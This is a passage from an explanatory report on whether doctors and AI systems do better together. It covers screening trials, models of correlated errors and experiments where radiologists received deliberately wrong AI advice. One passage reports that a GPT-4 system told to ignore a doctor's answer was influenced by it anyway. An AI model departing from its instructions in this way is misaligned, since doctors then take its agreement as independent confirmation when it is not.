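The lower bound cannot hold in general. With Δd = 1 it implies a gain of at least 20 percentage points, but the AI in the 1,000-question example is wrong on only 10% of the questions. The threshold also seems too strict. Guo and colleagues treat an error correlation of 0.8 as probably too high, but two members with that correlation who are each right on 75% of cases still disagree on 75 cases in 1,000. If going with the more confident member gave the right answer in 45 of those, the team would beat either member by about seven cases.

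Their data are more useful than the formula. They analysed 4,000 pairings of people with image classifiers. Combining answers gained an average of 4.2 percentage points in pairs below their threshold and 0.3 points in pairs above it, though the smaller gain could be chance. This fits the simpler conclusion that strongly correlated errors leave little to gain. Gains also rose with Δd, from 2.1 points in the lowest third of pairs to 5.8 in the highest.

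A less accurate AI can therefore be the better partner, as *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows with a similar model. Suppose one AI is right on 900 of the 1,000 questions but is equally confident about all of them. A person who cannot tell which answers are wrong can do no better than accept them all. Another AI is right on only 850, but it marks 250 answers as doubtful, including 130 of its 150 mistakes. If the person answers those 250 questions with the usual 80% accuracy, they get 200 right. The AI is right on 730 of the rest, so the team gets 930 right in total.

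The correlation between people and machines depends on the task and the system. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, had people and image classifiers of the time label 4,800 images with added noise. The estimated correlation between their underlying confidence scores was about 0.4 for a person and a classifier, compared with about 0.7 for two people and 0.65 to 0.75 for two classifiers. Mixed pairs were often more accurate than either two people or two classifiers, but not when the classifier was much weaker than the person.

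### Counting the same evidence twice

People may also misjudge how much new information the AI adds. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give an example in which one person in 1,000 has a disease. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. After one flag, the probability of disease is 6.5%. After two independent flags, it is 83.1%. But if the AI had only reread the doctor's evidence and always reached the same conclusion, its flag would add nothing and the probability would still be 6.5%. A doctor who believed 83.1% in that case would be treating overlapping information as independent, an error called correlation neglect. Amin and colleagues cite evidence that people do this, including an experiment with radiologists by Agarwal and others.

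In the model, the person estimates a number from prior knowledge and a private signal, then updates the estimate with the AI's signal. Each source has a precision (one divided by its variance): τ₀ for prior knowledge, τ_H for the person's signal and τ_A for the AI's. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's information that the person already has. The loss is the expected squared error.

- Human alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_H)
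- AI alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_A)
- Team with correlation neglect: 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The last term is the penalty for overlap. Comparing the team with the human alone shows that the AI always helps if λ is below one half. Above that, it helps only if τ_A > (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1), so a weak AI makes the person worse. Comparing the team with the AI alone gives the automation threshold. The AI does better without the person when

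τ_A > [τ_H − 2λτ₀ + √((τ_H − 2λτ₀)² + 8λτ_H(τ₀ + τ_H))] / (4λ).

As overlap rises, the precision at which the AI starts to help goes up and the automation threshold comes down. They meet at

λ̄ = 1/2 + τ_H / (2(τ₀ + τ_H)).

Above this overlap, the team is never the best arrangement, whatever the AI's skill. The human alone is best until the AI's precision passes the human's, and then the AI alone is best. With τ₀ = τ_H = 1, λ̄ is 0.75.

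| Overlap λ | Human alone best | Team best | AI alone best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | never | τ_A below 2.56 | above 2.56 |
| 0.50 | never | below 1.41 | above 1.41 |
| 0.60 | below 0.40 | 0.40 to 1.21 | above 1.21 |
| 0.80 | below 1 | never | above 1 |

When the overlap is 0.8 and the AI is exactly as precise as the person, each alone has a loss of 0.50 and the team has a loss of 0.51. If the person allowed for the overlap correctly, the team's loss would be 0.47. In this model, a team with such a person never does worse than either member alone, so the case for removing people comes entirely from their mistake about the overlap. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually wins if AI keeps improving and people's use of it doesn't. Training people to recognise repeated evidence, or showing them only what the AI adds, would raise the threshold at which automation wins.

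The model also holds λ roughly constant as AI improves, which is plausible while the AI uses the same kinds of information. A new sensor or a change in what the person examines would change λ.

### Tasks that break the assumptions

The counting rule applies to teams that choose between two answers and accept any answer on which both members agree. Clinicians don't always accept a shared answer. In the spinal X-ray study, they rejected one 26 times and were right to do so in 10 of those cases. The rule also doesn't cover questions with many possible answers, because both members can be wrong in different ways and a discussion may produce an answer that neither had. In numerical tasks, a team can blend the answers. If the true cost of a repair is $1,000 and the two estimates are $900 and $1,100, their average is exact. Ferrario proved that a team that only selects between its members' answers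 can never beat an imaginary judge who always picks the better one, whereas a team that blends numerical estimates sometimes can.

Deferral also depends on people being as accurate on the cases they receive as they were in the training records. They may be less accurate if they lose practice on easy cases or have to work faster. Counting errors equally is less of a problem, since a developer who knows how serious each kind of mistake is can weight the loss accordingly.

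Most of these results also treat a person's willingness to take advice as fixed. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) lets it depend on how often the AI contradicts people when they feel sure. An AI trained only to cover people's weak spots may often contradict them elsewhere, and they then ignore it when they need help. The paper instead uses two models, one trained to agree with people where they are confident and another trained to be accurate where they are not. On an image task, with reliance simulated from real people's accuracy and confidence, this raised team accuracy by up to 9% over a standard AI. However, the first model is trained to agree with people even when they are confident but wrong.

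## Breast cancer screening: which scans a radiologist still reads

Breast cancer screening programmes X-ray large numbers of women who have no symptoms. More than 99% of the scans, called mammograms, show no cancer, according to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, so radiologists spend most of their reading time on normal scans. This makes screening a natural place to try routing, and two recent trials have tested it with tens of thousands of women.

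### Double reading and three places for software

European guidelines recommend that two specialists read every mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. If they disagree or find a scan difficult, a pair of readers usually makes the decision together, which is called a consensus meeting in Sweden and arbitration in Britain. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. That is a modest gain for twice the work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

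*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of thirteen publications, sorts the uses of AI into three families.

- **Second reader.** The AI replaces one of the two people.
- **Triage.** The AI scores each scan, and the score determines how many people read it.
- **Marking aid.** The AI marks suspicious areas, and people make every decision.

The software has been accurate enough for the first use for some years. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in ScreenTrustCAD, a 2023 Swedish trial, one radiologist plus an AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09), and the AI alone found 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04).

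### MASAI: one radiologist for most scans

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) used AI both to triage scans and to mark suspicious areas on them. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading.

1. An AI system, Transpara 1.7, gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of scans fell on each score.
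2. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.
3. The radiologists could see the score throughout. On scans that scored 8 or more, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists had instructions to read the scan first and turn the marks on at the end.
4. They also had instructions to recall every woman whose score was in the top 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

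Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported the cancers found and the work involved. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in the *Lancet* as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
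|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An interval cancer is one that screening did not find and that was diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. These cancers tend to be more aggressive, so their number is an important measure of how well screening works. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists did not recall. The AI group needed 44.2% fewer readings, though this is a count of readings, not a measure of reading time.

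The main question was whether AI-supported reading was non-inferior to double reading, meaning not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. The researchers weighed the risk to women against the work saved and set the margin at 20% more interval cancers. The ratio of the interval cancer rate with AI-supported reading to the rate with double reading was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The top of that interval is below 1.20, so AI-supported reading was non-inferior.

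Passing the test does not show that the AI reduced interval cancers. The 95% interval includes 1.00 (no difference), and a gap of 11 cases among more than 100,000 women could easily be chance (p = 0.41). A *Lancet* press release, published by ecancer as *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), nevertheless announced a 12% reduction. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, called the same difference non-significant. Passing also does not show that the two arrangements are equal, since the data are compatible with about 0.3 more interval cancers per 1,000 women. Someone who considers that too many could accept all the trial's data and still reject the arrangement.

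The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but most of it comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the other group did, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4% (338/431). Including both screening and interval cancers, doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Random assignment makes the groups alike, so apart from chance, the 65 additional cancers would either have appeared later or never have caused harm. Finding the second kind, called overdiagnosis, leads to needless treatment.

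The types of cancer found suggest that earlier detection explains much of the difference. Of the 76 extra cancers at screening, 53 were invasive, and most of those were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ (still confined to where they began), with no increase in the lowest grade, which is the most likely to be harmless. Later screening rounds should provide better evidence, because they should find fewer cancers in the AI group if the AI led to earlier diagnoses.

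MASAI had no AI-alone group, so it cannot show complementarity. It also introduced the triage, the visible scores, the marks and the 1% instruction together, so the results don't show which of them helped radiologists find the extra cancers. All the scans came from one make of machine, and most of the sixteen radiologists were experienced.

The software has also changed since. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares versions 1.7 and 2.1. The share of screen-detected cancers given a score of 10 rose from 87.1% to 93.5% with the newer version. The share of interval cancers given that score stayed at about 45%, so more than half of them would still get only one reader under MASAI's rules. Many Swedish regions have begun to adopt AI-supported screening anyway, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

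### AITIC: no radiologist for low-risk scans

In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every scan. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) reports on the Spanish AITIC trial, which tested a strategy without that safeguard. The trial used the same version of Transpara as MASAI, on 31,301 women in Córdoba. Under this strategy, scans that scored 1 to 7 counted as normal without any human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help. The trial was paired: every scan also went through ordinary double reading, which allowed a comparison of the two strategies on the same cases.

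OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* gives the margin as a relative difference of 5%.

| | Double reading | AI strategy | Change (95% interval) | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 | −63.6% | |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 | +15.2% (6.6 to 24.4) | Yes, and superior |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% | +14.8% (9.0 to 20.6) | No |

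Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reported that the recall rate also met the margin, but according to the abstract it did not. Even the bottom of the interval, 9.0%, is well above the 5% margin.

The percentages work out to about 220 more women recalled and 30 more cancers found. About 13% of recalled women had cancer under either strategy, so the extra recalls found cancer about as often as the usual ones. A programme with spare clinic appointments might welcome the extra recalls, while one with long waiting lists might raise its threshold for recall.

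The effect also depended on the type of scan. With ordinary digital mammography, the AI strategy found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women and raised the share of women recalled by 1.3 percentage points. With tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image from several angles, the detection and recall rates stayed about the same and radiologists did 65.5% less reading.

The two strategies together found 252 cancers. The AI strategy missed 24 of them, 11 in scans that no radiologist read and 13 in scans that radiologists read with help from the AI. Nine of the 11 known misses in unread scans were in tomosynthesis scans, even though tomosynthesis had the steadiest overall results.

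Those 11 cancers amount to about one in every 1,800 unread scans. This is a minimum, because it leaves out any cancer that ordinary double reading also missed. The trial couldn't measure interval cancers for the AI strategy on its own, because two radiologists had in fact read every woman's scan and could recall her regardless of the AI's score.

### The NHS evaluation: AI as the second reader

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) requires two human readers. Researchers from Google and several NHS hospitals examined what would happen if version 1.2 of Google's mammography system replaced the second reader. They used old scans with 39 months of follow-up, so they could count both interval cancers and cancers found only at the next screening round, three years later. Sensitivity looks low by this standard because many of those cancers were hard or impossible to see on the original scan.

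In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) first compared the AI alone with the first human reader on scans from 115,973 women. The AI caught 54.1% of the cancers with a specificity of 94.3%, while the reader caught 43.7% with a specificity of 95.2%. The AI flagged a quarter of the interval cancers that two readers and arbitration had missed.

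Human readers would still make the final decision in cases sent to arbitration. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, added this step for 45,602 women at two London centres. One arm used the original decisions of both human readers, and the other used the first reader's decision and the AI's. When a centre's rules called for arbitration, two readers from a group of 22 reviewed the case together and decided. In the figures before arbitration, a recall by either reader counts as a recall.

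| | Two people, before | Person and AI, before | Two people, after | Person and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected cancers caught | 100% | 99.1% | 92.6% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers caught | 15.4% | 32.4% | 5.9% | 8.8% |
| Next-round cancers caught | 12.8% | 34.0% | 5.5% | 8.1% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 88.2% | 96.5% | 96.8% |

Before arbitration, the AI more than doubled the share of interval and next-round cancers caught. Arbitration removed most of that advantage. The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer, 80 of whom had interval or next-round cancers.

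The arbitrators also correctly overruled the AI on 2,307 women who did not have cancer, so 96% of their decisions to overrule it were right. Recalling all 2,400 women would have found cancer in about 4% of them, compared with 20% of the women this arm did recall. The arbitrators were therefore using the AI's advice selectively, and they missed cancers largely because they were avoiding many false alarms.

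The arbitrators also had reasons to doubt the AI in the cases they got wrong. In 36 of the 84 overruled cases where the researchers knew the cancer's position, the AI had marked the wrong place. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier scans, which the arbitrators could compare with the new ones but the AI could not. The screen showed boxes around suspicious areas but no scores, so a strong suspicion looked the same as a weak one. Warren and colleagues suggest showing the AI's confidence in each box and telling readers how cases turned out, feedback that most of the laboratory experiments on human-AI teams did not give.

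After arbitration, the arm with the AI was non-inferior on both sensitivity and specificity, with a margin of 5 percentage points for each. That margin is very loose for specificity, because a fall from 96.5% to 91.5% would more than double the number of false alarms. The loose margin made no difference here, since specificity was 0.3 points higher with the AI (from 0.0 to 0.6).

The AI cut first and second readings by 46%, after accounting for scans it could not process. But arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the centre that arbitrated every recall. If an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading, the net time saving is 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second.

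### What routing avoids and what it leaves open

People can follow AI advice when it is wrong, as radiologists did in an experiment with planted wrong ratings, or reject it when it is right, as the NHS arbitrators did 93 times. Routing avoids both errors on scans that nobody reads, and it saves the whole reading. An AI adviser leaves the person with the same scan to read and the advice to consider as well. AITIC's version of routing is cautious in one respect, since the AI can clear a woman by itself but cannot recall her.

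Dividing scans by a score threshold still only approximates the formal deferral rule, because the score estimates how likely cancer is, not whether the AI or a radiologist is more likely to be right. The benefit also doesn't extend to the remaining scans, which radiologists read with the AI's marks in front of them, so all the problems of AI advice apply to those readings.

Missed cancers in unread scans are hard to monitor. A clinic could have radiologists read a random sample, but at AITIC's rate, double reading could find only about one cancer in every 2,000 low-risk scans. A useful check would take tens of thousands of readings, which would cancel out much of the reading work saved. Otherwise, the clinic has to wait up to two or three years for missed cancers to appear between screenings or at the next one.

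An AI system can change its behaviour sooner than that. When Kelly and colleagues ran Google's system silently alongside live screening, with thresholds based on scans from 2016, it flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. Newer X-ray machines were probably part of the cause, and the researchers adjusted the thresholds after about two weeks. In a triage system, flagging too many women would only send radiologists more scans, but flagging too few would leave more cancers in the unread group, with no rise in recalls to reveal the problem.

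It is also unsettled who would be liable for a cancer missed on a scan that no radiologist read. The woman would have no radiologist's decision to challenge, so responsibility would have to fall on the clinic, the screening programme or the manufacturer. According to DenseBreast-info, an information site about breast screening, a radiologist always makes the final reading, for legal and ethical reasons and because patients prefer it. Elías-Cabot and colleagues call for research on the legal and safety questions, which their own trial could not test because radiologists read every scan.

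Triage also changes the work of the radiologists who still read scans. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) had three radiologists read 758 scans without telling them that half came from women with cancer. After consensus discussion, the radiologists caught 81% of the cancers with a specificity of 67%. The original readers of the same scans, in ordinary screening, had caught 61% with a specificity of 98%. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the three radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and became more willing to recall women. When they read the scans again with advice from an AI calibrated for ordinary screening, they caught 75% of the cancers and their specificity rose to 86%, closer to the AI's own settings.

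The comparison is imperfect because different radiologists did the original readings and could see more of the women's history. Half the cases on the list were also cancers, a far higher share than triage would produce. In AITIC, about 2% of the scans that reached radiologists under the AI strategy contained a known cancer, compared with 0.8% of all scans. Still, radiologists' greater readiness to recall women could explain part of the rise in AITIC's recall rate, and the AI's marks could too. MASAI's radiologists also knew which scans were high-risk, but they read the low-risk ones as well, and their specificity did not change.

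## Doctors given right and wrong advice by AI

Outside screening programmes that route scans, a doctor usually sees both the case and the AI's advice, then decides. The result depends on what the doctor does when the advice is wrong. Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice when one could have known better. Real systems may make too few mistakes to study easily, so researchers often show doctors wrong advice on purpose.

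### Planted errors in X-ray reading

In a 2023 experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists gave each scan a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The group sizes below come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

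| Experience | Radiologists | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced radiologists did almost as well as experts when the AI's advice was right. Based on their accuracy rates, the inexperienced radiologists would get about 62% of the last 40 scans right, less than the 70% they would have scored by copying every AI suggestion.

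However, nobody in this experiment read the scans without advice. The 12 scans with wrong suggestions may have been harder, which could explain some of the gap. If so, the radiologists might have misread some of them even without the wrong advice.

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested radiologists both with and without AI. The radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and said whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They worked without AI the first time and saw invented AI results in the other three sessions. These results were wrong for 12 X-rays, with four cancers marked normal and eight healthy chests marked abnormal, and right for the other 78. Six radiologists took part, but the analysis left out one who had not fully believed the cover story. The table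 covers only the 12 X-rays with wrong results.

| Condition | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept in the patient's file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted afterwards | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with a box around suspicious areas | 20.7% | 80.5% |

This is clear evidence of automation bias, because the same radiologists had found nearly all of these cancers on their own. The size of the effect is much less certain, since four cancers and five radiologists make only 20 readings per condition. The benefit of the box is also doubtful, because the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were reading those X-rays for the fourth time.

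Keeping the AI's result in the file made a significant difference only to false alarms. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists are less willing to disagree with an AI when the disagreement is on record. If so, some may have followed the advice without believing it.

### Mistakes made by real systems

Planted errors may not resemble a real system's mistakes. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used real errors made by a commercial product from Lunit. Ten experienced readers from Britain's breast screening programme read 60 mammograms without AI, then read them again with it six weeks later. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 healthy scans that it wrongly marked.

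On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. But on the healthy scans that it wrongly marked, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy scan that six of the ten readers marked as suspicious without help. The AI marked it too, but with suspicion scores of only 10 to 35 out of 100, and only two readers marked it after seeing the AI's suggestions. The low scores may have reassured them. The study counted any mark with a score of 10 or more as a positive suggestion, so some of the suggestions it classed as wrong may have been fairly good advice.

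False alarms from AI can mislead less experienced radiologists. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, had nine radiologists look for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 brain scans, with and without a commercial AI. Where the AI raised a false alarm, the three least experienced radiologists rated the vessel as certainly clear in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in 7 of 30 with it. The three most experienced did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it.

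The beginners also gained the most from the AI. The share of aneurysms they found rose from 69% to 100%. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, though this drop could be due to chance. Two of the nine radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it, which fits Bernstein and colleagues' explanation.

Experience seems to protect doctors from wrong AI advice much more in some studies than in others. In Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, 20 radiology residents chose how to manage invented patients after reading a report and an AI estimate of cancer risk. When the estimate was wrong, early-stage residents' accuracy fell from 77.3% to 45.3%, but advanced residents' accuracy hardly changed (90.7% and 89.3%). The very experienced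 radiologists in the mammogram experiment, however, did far worse with wrong advice. One possible reason is that the residents read written descriptions of the findings, which leave less room for doubt than a mammogram. The wrong estimates also differed from the right ones by at least 33 percentage points, which may have helped the advanced residents notice the errors.

### Doctors trained to question AI

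Training doctors to use AI critically did not prevent wrong advice from misleading them in a trial conducted in Pakistan in mid-2025 and published in *NEJM AI* in 2026. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that all 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% did. Half the doctors had access to the original recommendations, and the other half to versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

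| | Original advice | Errors in three cases | Raw difference | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points |

The raw difference is one group's score subtracted from the other's, and the adjusted difference comes from the researchers' statistical model. Both are averages over all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the raw drop in the reasoning score on the three with flawed advice was about 23 points. Both groups had ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice.

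The same team then tested a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half the doctors also saw the warning, which consisted of ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour based on the average judgment of three language models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

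The "nudge" did more than its name suggests, because a red light on a particular recommendation is new evidence about that case, and a doctor would be right to use it. The nudge may work less well outside the experiment. The researchers had inserted the errors, so three other models could probably detect many of them. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, the other models may make the same one, and the doctor would then see a green light. The trial also did not test the two parts of the nudge separately, or compare either group with doctors who had no AI.

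### How often advice can be wrong and still help

None of this means that doctors should refuse AI advice, because right advice also raises their accuracy. Whether advice helps on average depends on how often it is wrong. Let e be the share of cases with wrong advice, and let A_right, A_wrong and A_none be a doctor's accuracy with right advice, wrong advice and no advice. The doctor's average accuracy with the AI is

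(1 − e)·A_right + e·A_wrong.

The advice helps if this is greater than A_none. Rearranging gives the break-even error rate:

e < (A_right − A_none) / (A_right − A_wrong).

This assumes that the doctor would do equally well without help on both kinds of case. If the AI tends to be wrong on harder cases, we have to compare the doctor's accuracy with and without advice within each kind. If G is the gain in accuracy on cases with right advice and L is the loss on cases with wrong advice, the advice helps if e < G / (G + L).

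*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) measured all the necessary quantities in 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers, who take X-rays and in Britain sometimes report on them. Each participant looked at three X-ray examinations of arms or hands and decided whether anything was wrong. They then saw the AI's heatmap and diagnosis and could change their answer.

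| Participants | Gain with right advice | Loss with wrong advice | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiographers | 13.4 points | 4.8 points | 74% |
| Students | 13.0 points | 9.6 points | 58% |

The researchers deliberately chose a poor AI. It was wrong on 9 of the study's 21 examinations (43%), which is below both break-even rates, so even this system helped on average. Those break-even rates are probably too high for ordinary practice. Participants had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, which may have made wrong advice easier to resist, and some of the gain may have come from looking at the images again.

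The break-even rate can also be very low when doctors are already very good at a task, because they have little to gain from right advice and can still be misled by wrong advice. Bernstein and colleagues' radiologists caught the four cancers 97.3% of the time without AI, but 67.0% of the time when the AI wrongly marked them as normal and its result was kept on file. Right advice could have raised 97.3% to 100% at most. For cancers that easy, advice is harmful on average if it is wrong more than about 8% of the time (2.7/(2.7 + 30.3)).

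A larger study also found more harm from bad advice than benefit from good. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) summarises an experiment in which clinicians (457, according to *The Hospitalist*) diagnosed written cases. Their accuracy rose by 4.4 points with a standard model that explained its predictions and fell by 11.3 points with a systematically biased model. Explanations did not reduce the harm from the biased model. These figures don't fit the formula exactly, because the standard model was not always right.

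The AI advice was deliberately wrong for 13% of the chest X-rays, 30% of the last 40 mammograms and half of the cases for some of the doctors in Pakistan. These error rates are much higher than doctors should expect from a good system. By comparison, experts in a Kenyan trial judged 4.2% of an AI's most serious warnings to be unsafe or inappropriate. The average results of experiments with planted errors therefore make AI advice look worse than it would be in practice.

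However, putting a real error rate of 4% into the formula while keeping the old value of A_wrong would be too optimistic. Doctors have reason to stay alert when they see a mistake in every third case, but if they see only one a month, they may stop checking and miss a larger share of the mistakes.

A single error rate can also hide the fact that most of an AI's alarms are false. Kim and colleagues put the prevalence of brain aneurysms at about 2%. Suppose an AI examines 1,000 people, finds 19 of the 20 aneurysms and wrongly flags 98 of the 980 healthy people. It is wrong about only 99 people (about 10%), but 98 of its 117 alarms (84%) are false. A clinic that wants to know whether the alarms help should use 84% in the formula, not 10%.

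### Ignoring good advice

Doctors also reject correct advice. In the experiment by Agarwal and others that Amin and colleagues cite for correlation neglect, radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own reading. Agarwal and others concluded that most cases should go to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help.

*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* is a study of doctors examining the gullet for signs of disease. In 16% of assessments, the doctor disregarded a correct AI suggestion and made a wrong diagnosis. A correct suggestion led the doctor to change a wrong first answer to a right one in only 8% of assessments.

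The best-known example with a language model is a trial run in late 2023 and reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). Doctors worked through written cases with their usual resources, and half of them could also use GPT-4. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) gives the scores as 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

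Some of the doctors probably never got the answers that scored 92%, because they had to write their own questions to GPT-4 and about a third of them had never used generative AI before. So they didn't necessarily ignore excellent advice. Trouble getting good advice calls for a better interface or more practice, whereas accepting it is a matter of trust.

Later results are more favourable. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* reports a trial, also using GPT-4, with 92 doctors making decisions about treatment and testing. According to Mitchell (2025) in *Better Together*, doctors with the chatbot did better and spent more time on each case. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, published in September 2026, doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of simulated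 consultations with an AI assistant and 65% without one. After adjustment, the difference was 12.3 percentage points (2.7 to 22.6).

### Whether the doctor or the AI answers first

If doctors rely on the AI too much or discount it, having the doctor and the AI judge the case separately and then compare answers might help. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They enrolled 70 doctors in December 2024 and January 2025 and used a GPT-4 system instructed to collaborate. The system analysed the case, listed where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, commented on each diagnosis and invited discussion.

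The trial compared two workflows. In one, doctors pasted the case into the AI and saw its analysis before answering. In the other, doctors answered first, pasted both the case and their answer into the AI, and could then revise their answer.

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

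Doctors scored higher with the AI, in either order, than with conventional resources, and the difference between the two orders could be due to chance. Neither group of doctors outscored the AI alone, so the trial shows that the AI helped doctors (augmentation) but not that doctors and AI together do better than either alone (complementarity).

The doctors who saw the AI's opinion after giving their own first answers scored 75% before seeing it and 82% afterward. Taking a second look at the case might have produced part of that rise. After they reviewed the AI's opinion, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

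The two judgments were also less independent than the design intended. Doctors in the AI-first group read the AI's analysis before giving their own. In the other group, the AI was given the doctor's answer and told to disregard it, but the answer sometimes influenced its analysis anyway. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had been given them first, and 3% of the time when it had not. Such agreement partly reflects the doctor's own opinion, so it is weaker confirmation than a doctor might assume. Software could prevent both kinds of influence by generating the AI's analysis without access to the doctor's answer and showing it only after the doctor has answered.

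Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring as Goh and colleagues, and the AI alone did about equally well in both trials. They therefore credit the larger gain to the collaborative design. That is plausible, but the doctors' experience with AI could also explain it, since only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. Testing ordinary GPT-4 and the custom system in the same trial would separate the two explanations.

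### Patients in Kenyan clinics

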